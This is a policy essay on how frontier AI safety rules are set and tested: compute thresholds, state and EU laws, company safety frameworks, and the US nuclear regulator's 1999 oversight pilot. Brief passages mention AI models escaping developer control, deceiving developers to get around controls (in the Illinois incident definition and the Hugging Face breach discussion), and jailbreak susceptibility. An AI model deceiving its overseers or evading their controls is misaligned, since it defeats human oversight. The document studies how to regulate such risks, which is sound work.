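In October Anthropic had also been showing legislators a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

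The trigger's wording resembles that of California's law, which uses the same figures to help define the risks that developers must plan for. Nobody has tried using those figures to decide when a government may stop a release. The word "imminent" could cause more trouble than the figures, because evaluators can measure what a model is able to do but have no good way to show that someone is about to use it for an attack. A trigger this narrow would produce few false alarms but might miss many real threats.

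In *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, says he wants federal agencies to write a common scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Kelly unveiled the framework on November 17, according to Targeted News Service.

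Kelly also proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities. A company could not dismiss the examiners, which answers one of the main objections to METR's position at Anthropic.

Testing the scale on real incidents is a sensible, fast kind of shadow run. For the Hugging Face breach, for example, the agencies could ask what level the draft scale would have given OpenAI's models beforehand and whether that level's safeguards would have prevented the breach. But a test based only on incidents can't show whether the scale is too strict, so the agencies would also need to run it on models that caused no serious incidents. Suppose they have records of ten models that caused serious incidents and forty that did not. A scale that put all fifty in the top level would pass a test on the ten, but it would also impose the heaviest safeguards on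 forty models that had done no harm. The agencies would also have little to test the biological part of the scale on, since the AI incidents of 2026 mostly involved hacking.

Six months may be enough for only a first draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed another proposed federal framework and found that its main requirements depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not exist yet. It expected these to take several years to build. Kelly's examiners would face a similar shortage, because they would have to judge whether safeguards matched a model's risk before anyone had agreed how to measure that risk.

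The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on December 4, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and ban the most dangerous ones. It would impose these rules without trying out the tests first. This makes sense if missing one dangerous system could be catastrophic, but the first version of the tests would determine which products were legal.

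The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would make part of its text easier to correct by letting an official raise the thresholds that determine which developers it covers, without a new act of Congress (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Raising the thresholds would exempt smaller developers, but an official who found that the law had missed a dangerous developer would need the power to lower them. Kelly's plan sets a date for publishing the hazard levels but not for revising them, so the first version could stay in force for years unless Congress adds a mandatory review.

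## The compute threshold and California's frontier AI law

In an October 2023 order, President Biden used 10²⁶ operations as a temporary cut-off for deciding which AI developers had to report to the government. President Trump later revoked the order, but by July 2026 three states had written the same figure into law.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations refers to training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. For ordinary language models, a rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose Heron, the invented model, has 500 billion weights and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The developer then adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The new total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is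 over the threshold, because the state laws count later training as well as the first run.

### From placeholder to statute

Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied only until the Secretary issued that definition. The order did not explain why it used this figure. Outside analysts estimated that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold was about five times higher and would first affect the next generation of models. The order used a threshold of 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters evidently did not think one figure suited every danger.

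European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ a few weeks later. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above that level is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Since 10²⁵ was about half the estimated compute for GPT-4, the European threshold covered the strongest models that already existed. The tenfold gap between the two figures seems to come from the choice to cover existing models, since neither side had measured how much compute makes a model dangerous.

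The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 that kept the 10²⁶ threshold, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The threshold also appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued that month. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the framework as using the threshold to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration dropped the framework too.

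California's legislature included a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but requires much less of developers.

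New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the two states' laws originally differed in their definitions, obligations and penalties, and an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned New York's law with California's. Illinois followed with its own law in July. The main duties in all three laws apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

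Legislators had a decent reason to copy the threshold, because a developer can do one calculation and know where it stands in all three states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts New York's choice with the patchwork of conflicting state laws that some people feared. But agreement among legislatures is not evidence of how dangerous a model is, and it makes the threshold harder to change, because a state that changes it alone loses the benefit of matching the others.

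### The same ability for less compute

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), gives data on how the company's models had improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the finding most awkward for legislators, which is that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ operations.

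Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, added the same day that some models had used far less compute. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) says he attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up further as AI took over more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much.

Anthropic did not say which models were below the compute threshold. In a forum discussion of the announcement, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter pointed out that the wording was consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded it. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the state laws, and its framework must cover those models. Its smaller models would not be subject to the duties that apply to individual models.

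Better algorithms can greatly increase the ability a model reaches with a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models tested on different ones. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to the level of ability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order.

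| Date | Operations needed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1 × 10²⁶ | starting point |
| October 2024 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ ÷ 6 |
| October 2025 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ ÷ 36 |
| October 2026 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 10²⁶ ÷ 216 |

The result depends heavily on the rate. Earlier research estimated a fall closer to threefold a year, which would give 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, eight times as much. Developers also differ in efficiency (McCandlish believes Anthropic is ahead of its peers), so a figure based on the most efficient developer's methods will be too low for the others. And no one has shown that the compute needed to train a model that can help with a biological weapon falls at the same rate as the compute needed to reach a given score on a general benchmark.

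Even on the slower estimate of threefold a year, the threshold has effectively moved by a factor of 27. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that governments lower it to 10²⁵ operations. That tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress at the slower rate, or about fifteen months at sixfold a year.

The recommendation goes against Anthropic's narrow interest, since McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect his company more than most others. It also shows how much legislators depend on what companies choose to tell them. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Legislators who relied on public estimates could not have known how many Claude models would fall below the threshold.

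### Two meanings of "frontier"

A year earlier, many researchers worried instead that compute thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold, and between 45 and 148 the American one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, likewise concluded that any such rule would have to cover many models or raise its threshold over time.

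These forecasts don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because a compute threshold can serve two purposes. A threshold meant to cover the leading models of the day should rise as training runs grow. But to cover every model able to cause a certain amount of harm, it should fall as training becomes more efficient, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long.

California's law is aimed at both the most advanced developers and models that could cause catastrophic harm. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the definition of a frontier developer should apply to companies "who are themselves at the frontier". But the law defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a model that can cause such harm remains just as dangerous after a competitor trains a bigger one.

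The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one leaves out dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold to the table's last figure, 4.6 × 10²³ operations, would make the first problem severe. That is only about 1.5 times the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations it took to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The revenue test would spare small companies from most duties, but large ones would have to file paperwork on many ordinary models.

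### The case for counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute as a first filter to find models that might be risky, then require notification, evaluations and risk assessments. Under this approach, the results of those assessments, not the compute figure, should determine the safeguards. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

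Compute has advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The calculation costs almost nothing, and a university laboratory or small start-up can immediately see that it is far below the threshold.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to check. A regulator with access to a company's records could calculate it from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the efficiency of the run, but the public sees only estimates, and Anthropic's announcement showed how wrong these can be. Estimates made before training are also less certain than they used to be. Heron's developer could predict the 9 × 10²⁵ operations of the first run, but the amount of reinforcement learning that follows may depend on how well the model performs.

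A first filter should also err on the side of catching too many models, since catching a harmless one means some extra paperwork, while a dangerous one that slips through may get no legal scrutiny. The American threshold errs toward catching too few. Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models were thought to exceed it. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Carnegie also warned that efficiency gains could put more capable models under the threshold. Anthropic's announcement therefore confirmed a weakness that people had known about from the start.

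Switching to another single measure would create other problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

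### Who can change the number

| Rule | Line | Who can move it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Commerce Secretary | Commerce proposed keeping it; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | European Commission | Still 10²⁵ when the first duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | First advice due by January 1, 2027 |
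| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Legislature | Law takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's law, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Legislature, with yearly advice from the state emergency agency | First advice due by January 1, 2029 |

The European mechanism is the most flexible. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model does not. These powers make the threshold less important, because the Commission can still act if it learns of a dangerous model below it.

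An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators removed this power and required a report to the legislature instead, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025). They also dropped mandatory audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report on the definitions as due by January 1, 2027, with another due every year after that. This is a weak form of forced review, because the department has to recommend something but 10²⁶ remains in force if the legislature does nothing. At sixfold a year, a figure that is right when the department starts its review will be six times too high if a new law takes a year to pass.

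The criteria for the review also favour compute. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published on Public.Law, directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A capability test can't be applied before training and usually isn't simple. The department could fully follow its instructions and recommend a different number of operations without considering whether operations are still the right measure.

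The problem would be worse in federal law. ARI, an advocacy group, notes in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can probably fix its statute, whereas changes to a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement that they are needed. ARI wants any federal version to give agencies the authority to set and enforce standards for companies.

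### Company rules with legal force

The compute threshold determines which companies California's law covers, but the law leaves what they must do largely up to them. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and requires them only to explain whether and how they assess and limit the risks.

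The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company's framework to describe how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to incidents, among other topics. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

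Suppose Heron's company has written its 60 percent mark into such a framework. If a model scores 63 and the company ignores the result, it has broken the law. If it first raises the mark to 65 and publishes a reason, it has probably complied. The law makes it harder for a company to violate its published framework, but does little to stop it from openly lowering its standards.

Frameworks were already vague before these laws existed, and legal liability may give companies another reason to keep them that way. A company that promises to finish its review in ten days risks a fine if it misses the deadline, while one that promises a "timely" review is fairly safe.

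Some developers have dealt with this by keeping two documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI likewise has its governance framework alongside the Preparedness Framework. This lets a company experiment in the voluntary policy without creating a legal duty each time, but an outsider who reads an ambitious promise now has to check which document it is in.

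All three states' laws share the outline AEI describes (transparency, frameworks and incident reports) but differ in the details. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison, says California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

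The states' different deadlines will probably make a poor natural experiment, because the same few companies operate in all three states. Once the New York and Illinois rules apply, a company will presumably work to the 72-hour limit everywhere, leaving no comparison group that uses only the 15-day limit.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted material and cannot have a financial interest in the developer, though the developer may pay for the work and restrict copying and note-taking. Those terms are stronger than some that METR accepted in 2026. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors lack safety expertise and safety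 researchers often lack audit experience.

### The first year in California

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, who studied the law for the Carnegie Endowment, call its approach "trust but verify." Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. A year after the law passed, the researchers still saw it as a critical first step, but they found that California needed to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

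The first two items are serious gaps in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. The reviewers' criticism carries more weight than their praise, because one member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and another now works at the state emergency office, which receives the incident reports.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how an incident can stay outside the reporting system. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10²⁶ line alone had left the incident outside regulation. Lowering the line might not have been enough to bring it in. The Illinois law, which uses nearly the same definition as California's, counts an event as a critical safety incident in four cases:

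- someone gains access to the model's weights or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

No one has reported a death or injury from the breach, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception, but the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. The definition may not have required anyone to report the breach, even though a state would surely want to hear about it.

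California could have found this gap with a shadow run before the law took effect. Officials could have spent an afternoon going through a list of ten or twenty real and invented events and marking which ones a company would have to report, and they still can. The state is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in January 2027. If the summary is nearly empty, readers will not know whether 2026 was a safe year or the definition was too narrow.

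California may also be moving away from letting companies write their own rules. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in a release titled *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union involved more people in writing the details. From September 2024, independent experts led nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, in drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models. They published three drafts, collected comments on each, and finished on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

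The safety chapter also relies on frameworks that companies write, but it requires more than California's law does. Companies have to define tiers of risk, justify them and explain when they would stop. They have to send reports on their models to the Commission's AI Office, and in most cases they need independent outside evaluators. The public sees much less than the office does, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to manage the risk.

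Three rounds of comment can reveal unclear wording, but they can't show how a company behaves once the code applies to it. The EU left a year to find that out. The legal duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. The AI Office said that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

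That year was a phase-in and only partly a pilot. Officials could learn which reports were useless and which deadlines were too short, and the code is easier to revise than the act. But the act had already set the date when fines would begin, so officials could not have postponed them without new legislation, whatever they learned. The EU also announced no comparison or target that outsiders could have used to judge whether the year had gone well.

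European fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A developer might rationally accept the Californian fine to avoid delaying a launch, but would be unlikely to accept the European one.

Developers can also respond to a law by delaying or withholding models where it applies. GovAI, a research institute, notes that companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. The EU's AI Act cannot fully explain this, since it does not apply in the UK, but officials who count only the companies that comply would miss those that stay out of the market because of the law.

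### Whether current practice becomes the standard

CSIS describes the growing agreement on published frameworks as a "coevolution" of governments and companies. Companies wrote frameworks voluntarily, governments made them compulsory, and companies then adjusted them to fit the law. The Illinois law makes this link explicit by requiring companies to explain how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

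Companies' current practices could therefore become the legal measure of what is reasonable. If every developer tests its models twice a year, each can say it follows the consensus, even if nobody has shown that this is often enough. The form of the frameworks has also become fixed. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to describe their capability thresholds, even if they would rather use another kind of threshold.

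The content of companies' frameworks is much less fixed. Anthropic has revised its voluntary policy repeatedly without needing a legislature's approval. If California had set the thresholds itself in 2025, they would probably have been out of date within a year, as 10²⁶ was. This is the best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks.

The parts most likely to become entrenched are the compute threshold, the revenue threshold, the 50-casualty threshold and the definition of an incident. Legislators wrote these themselves and copied them from one another, and no one tested them first.

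The January report gives California a chance to test at least the compute threshold. The Department of Technology could ask developers for the training compute of every model they released in 2026, and whether the model reached one of their own capability thresholds or was involved in a serious incident. Suppose they list 40 models, and six gave cause for concern. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations might cover ten models, including two of the six, while one of 10²⁵ might cover 30, including all six.

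The lower threshold would then cover four more worrying models, but also 16 more harmless ones. If developers must publish a report for each model above the threshold, 16 extra reports are a small burden. If they instead had to wait for government permission to release each model, the same threshold could delay 24 harmless products, and the state would need a more accurate test.

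## The nuclear regulator's 1999 trial of thresholds and escalation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's commercial reactors, tested its thresholds before relying on them. In the late 1990s it wanted fixed thresholds for judging how safely a plant was running, and a fixed response for each threshold a plant crossed. It tried the system on 13 of the country's 103 reactors from May to November 1999, and extended it to almost all the rest in April 2000.

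The new system, the Reactor Oversight Process, replaced one in which officials graded plants from 1 to 3 in areas such as maintenance and engineering. In *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (1999), William Travers, the head of the NRC's staff, conceded that the old approach was often subjective and its results hard to predict, and asked the commissioners to approve a pilot. In its history *Reactor Oversight Process*, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group critical of the NRC, traces the end of the old grades to March 1996, when *Time* magazine put safety problems at the Millstone plant on its cover.

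### Indicators, colours and the Action Matrix

The process divides safe operation into seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. One covers the events that start accidents, another the systems that stop them, and a third emergency planning. The NRC judges each area by performance indicators that the company reports and by the findings of its own inspectors. Every result gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red.

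The 1999 plan had about twenty indicators. One counted unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or nearly ten months. Up to three was green, more than three white, more than six yellow and more than 25 red.

Some of the thresholds between green and white came from existing practice. The staff raised the limit on downtime for emergency power from 2.5 to 3.8 percent to accommodate two-week outages (3.8 percent of a year), which the rules already allowed. They raised two other limits from 1.5 to 2 percent to match the industry's goals. Green therefore meant something close to "normal for the industry", so a green rating was reassuring only if the industry's usual performance was safe.

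Inspection findings are harder to rate because they can involve anything from a broken wire to a design error. An inspector first screens out trivial faults, then works out which accidents each remaining fault would make more likely or harder to stop, how often such accidents begin, how long the fault lasted and what other equipment could still protect the reactor. The inspector then uses two tables to convert the answers into a colour. If the result is serious or disputed, a risk analyst does a fuller calculation.

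Suppose a broken pump would have helped cool the reactor after a loss of outside power, which happens about once in 10 to 100 years. The 1999 tables give these colours. A "train" is a complete set of equipment that can do the job alone.

| How long the fault lasted | Two independent trains left | One system with built-in backup left | One train left | Nothing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 days | White | Yellow | Red | Red |
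| 3 to 30 days | Green | White | Yellow | Red |
| Less than 3 days | Green | Green | White | Red |

Each of the first two steps to the right means the remaining protection is roughly ten times as likely to fail, and the last step is an even larger increase. Inspectors start from cautious assumptions, which produce some false alarms at first. The company has a strong incentive to point these out, and it can present evidence for a lower rating.

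The Action Matrix then combines the colours and sets the NRC's response. The version here is shortened from the March 1999 plan.

| Results | Who meets the company | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| All green | Resident inspector | Routine ("baseline") inspection; the company fixes its own faults |
| One or two white, in different cornerstones | Branch chief or division director | Follow-up inspection |
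| Two white or one yellow in a cornerstone, or three white in a broader area | Division director or regional administrator | Inspection of the cause; company assesses itself under NRC oversight |
| One red, several yellow, or repeated or multiple degraded cornerstones | Head of the NRC's staff, or the commissioners | Team inspection; improvement plan; possibly a formal order |
| Unacceptable performance overall | The commissioners | Plant may not operate |

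Graded responses ease the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, where a single verdict could have meant stopping work. An inspector who rates a pump failure white is asking for another inspection, which is much easier than asking for a plant to close. However, the last row doesn't specify a number of findings of any colour, so the decision to shut a plant down still depends on judgment.

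### A week with old records

Before the pilot, the staff spent five days in February 1999 applying the draft rules to past records from four sites. The case of Millstone's second reactor shows how the system works.

In 1994, five of the six indicators that the reviewers had for the reactor were green. The sixth, which counted failures of safety systems, was white. The reviewers rated five inspection findings green and one white, for repeated failures of two valves in the auxiliary feedwater system, which helps cool the reactor when the normal water supply fails.

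The two white results were in the same cornerstone, so the reactor belonged in the third row of the matrix. A regional manager would have met the company, and inspectors would have looked for the cause of the failures. The reviewers saw essentially no difference between this response and what the NRC had done, although the head of the NRC's staff had also met the company's board, a step the matrix reserves for the fourth row. The reactor reached that row in 1995 because of a fault that could have jammed valves needed for emergency cooling, which the reviewers rated red.

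Under the matrix, the recommendation would therefore have been firm action at Millstone well before the plant appeared on the cover of *Time*. But the reviewers were relying on findings from intensive inspections that the NRC had already been carrying out there.

The D.C. Cook plant in Michigan had all green results in 1996 and stayed green until a special team examined its design in 1997. The team found faults serious enough for red ratings, including some that dated from the plant's construction. The company had already reviewed many of the faults and closed the cases. The special inspection was outside the NRC's normal programme, and the reviewers warned that the new routine inspections might not include much of this kind of work either.

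An NRC manual describes a separate check of the indicators against plants the agency had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones, but were less good at separating average levels of performance. They also missed some poor plants whose problems were in their design. The staff responded to the Cook result by asking for more attention to design in routine inspections. This addressed the design gap, but problems could still go undetected in any other part of a plant that routine inspections skipped.

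### Nine sites and twenty criteria

The pilot ran for six months, from May 30 to November 27, 1999, at nine sites across the NRC's four regions. The new rules took effect at these sites, which stopped receiving the old inspections and ratings. The NRC also handled violations there under a new enforcement policy.

The staff chose plants with a mix of reactor types, ages and past grades. Where possible, they picked companies that had volunteered or had helped an industry group develop the process. They excluded plants in long shutdowns caused by poor performance. This selection was sensible for testing whether the paperwork worked, but poor for testing whether the staff could use the process to recognise a plant in serious trouble, because it left out the most obvious examples.

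They also set success criteria in advance, many of them numerical. A panel judged the results in December, and its verdicts appear in *Final Report of the Pilot Program Evaluation Panel* (Travers, 1999). The NRC called the panel independent, but six of its thirteen members worked for the agency and five for the industry, including four at companies with plants in the pilot. The other two came from an Illinois state agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

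The report refers to 19 criteria but lists 20. The panel found that the pilot had met ten and failed four. It could not decide whether the pilot had met another four, and it did not examine the last two, which concerned internal computer systems.

| Criterion | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate indicators | Each indicator correct at eight of nine sites | Failed; errors fell but did not stop |
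| Clear inspection procedures | Hours within 25 percent of the average at eight of nine sites | Failed; hours varied widely |
| Prompt ratings | All detailed ratings within 120 days | Failed |
| Prompt public data | Online within 30 days for eight of nine sites | Failed |
| Less inspection work | Fewer hours than before | Undecided |
| Inspections that cover enough | No serious problems outside their scope | Undecided |
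| A more efficient process | Less NRC effort overall | Undecided |
| Appropriate burden on companies | Feedback from staff, industry and public | Undecided |

Some of the criteria had changed since March. The original plan called for savings of about 15 percent in inspection work and in the NRC's overall effort, while the panel's version called for only some saving. The original plan had also assigned the panel to check whether inspectors had rated findings correctly, but in the later version a support team for the rating process did this. There may have been good reasons for the changes, but they made the tests easier to pass or less independent.

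The NRC had described a failed criterion as a potential problem to address before national use. The panel still recommended going ahead, provided the staff dealt with the issues it raised. This was reasonable for the four failures, because each had a practical remedy, such as clearer definitions or faster publication. The undecided criteria were a bigger concern. The panel said it was too early to judge whether the inspections covered enough, yet it found that indicators and inspections together gave an adequate picture of safety. It based the second finding largely on the absence of serious counterexamples. Thirteen reactors running for six months add up to at most six and a half reactor-years, which is very little experience for drawing conclusions about rare failures.

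Less than three weeks into the pilot, the NRC's commissioners set April 1, 2000, as the start date for national use. They had pushed the date back from January to allow more time for learning, and they kept the final decision for themselves. But by February the staff had done so much work to prepare for the April date that a delay would have been awkward.

### What the pilot changed

*Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (Travers, 2000) lists the changes that followed the pilot. Companies got 21 days instead of 14 to report their indicators. The staff dropped an indicator of leakage from the containment building because plants measured it differently. They also rewrote most of the inspection procedures and added rules for the rare cases in which officials might depart from the Action Matrix.

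They also gave regional offices eight weeks instead of four to finish their assessments. The staff had concluded early in the pilot that the four-week deadline was impractical, although the panel had counted it as met. Anthropic likewise lengthened a deadline in 2024 after finding it hard to keep. The panel thought the 120-day limit on ratings was too long for serious findings and wanted it shortened. In 2002 the NRC was still planning to make ratings faster.

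The pilot also revealed an error in the method. When the staff compared their rating worksheets with the companies' own risk models, they found that the worksheets left out some of the ways a reactor core could be damaged, and so understated the risk. The panel had judged the ratings accurate, but it had checked only whether inspectors followed the guidance. To correct the worksheets, the staff had to visit every plant, and they expected to finish about a month after the national launch. Until then, risk analysts would rate any finding that looked serious.

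### What it left open

The pilot produced only three white findings and a few white indicators. Travers reported that it therefore used only the first two columns of the Action Matrix, which cover all-green plants and isolated white results. Near the end, the staff tested the more serious responses on paper, using real events at plants outside the pilot. This showed that officials could follow the instructions, but not how a company would react to an unwelcome order or whether senior officials would hesitate to give one.

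In a survey, regional staff disagreed about the most important question about the system, which was whether the process would reveal a decline in safety before a plant had lost much of its safety margin. Travers attributed the doubts partly to a lack of experience with problem plants and expected them to ease over time. The pilot provided no evidence either way, since no plant in it had declined that far.

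A related dispute was about weaknesses that affect a whole plant, such as careless work or a poor system for fixing faults. The designers assumed that these would show up in the colour ratings soon enough. Some panel members wanted a way for the NRC to step in earlier, while others feared a return to the subjective judgments of the old system. As a compromise, the staff decided that inspectors could describe such weaknesses in their letters, but that the NRC would take no extra action until a result was rated white or worse.

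The new enforcement policy was another large untested change. The NRC would no longer fine companies for most violations that the process could rate, because it expected extra inspections and meetings with senior officials to deter violations just as well. A six-month trial at cooperative plants could not show whether that was true.

The expected savings also did not appear. The new process took about as much NRC effort as the old one, and sometimes slightly more, although some of that effort came from doing things for the first time.

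Vietti-Cook (2000), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the commissioners' approval on March 28, subject to the staff finishing the remaining work. The process took effect at every operating commercial plant except D.C. Cook, which stayed under special supervision. The staff had to report on the first year by June 2001, but the process would remain in force whatever the report found. The commissioners still expected to make corrections. In May, Vietti-Cook (2000), in a second *Staff Requirements* memorandum, told the staff that national use "will inevitably reveal issues that were not exposed in the pilot program".

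### The hole at Davis-Besse

Less than two years later, on March 5, 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio happened to find a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the plant's cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the hole covered 20 to 30 square inches, and only a thin stainless steel liner, which was not designed to hold the pressure, was holding it back.

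The GAO (2004), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue facing the industry in 2002. Its report includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector had a chance to see during a shutdown in 2000.

The colours had evidently given inspectors no reason to look harder. Working notes from NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) explain that inspectors could not go beyond the routine inspections unless they had a finding worse than green. But the routine inspections left out structures and passive parts, which work without moving or switching on, such as the lid. The rule was therefore circular, because inspectors might have needed a closer look to get such a finding.

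The leak indicator was little help either, because it turned white only when a plant's leaks reached half the legal limit. A small leak can damage steel for years without coming near that threshold. Travers had warned in February 2000 that plants usually ran so far below such limits that this group of indicators would rarely, if ever, change from green.

The pilot could hardly have caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which did not take part, and six months is a short time to notice slow corrosion. Even a longer pilot would have judged plants by the same indicators and inspections, so it would have recorded a corroding plant as green. The week spent on old records came closer to revealing this problem, because D.C. Cook had also looked green until someone examined a part of the plant that routine inspections skipped. With little extra work, the staff could have listed other serious faults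 from the industry's past and asked which indicator or inspection would have revealed each one.

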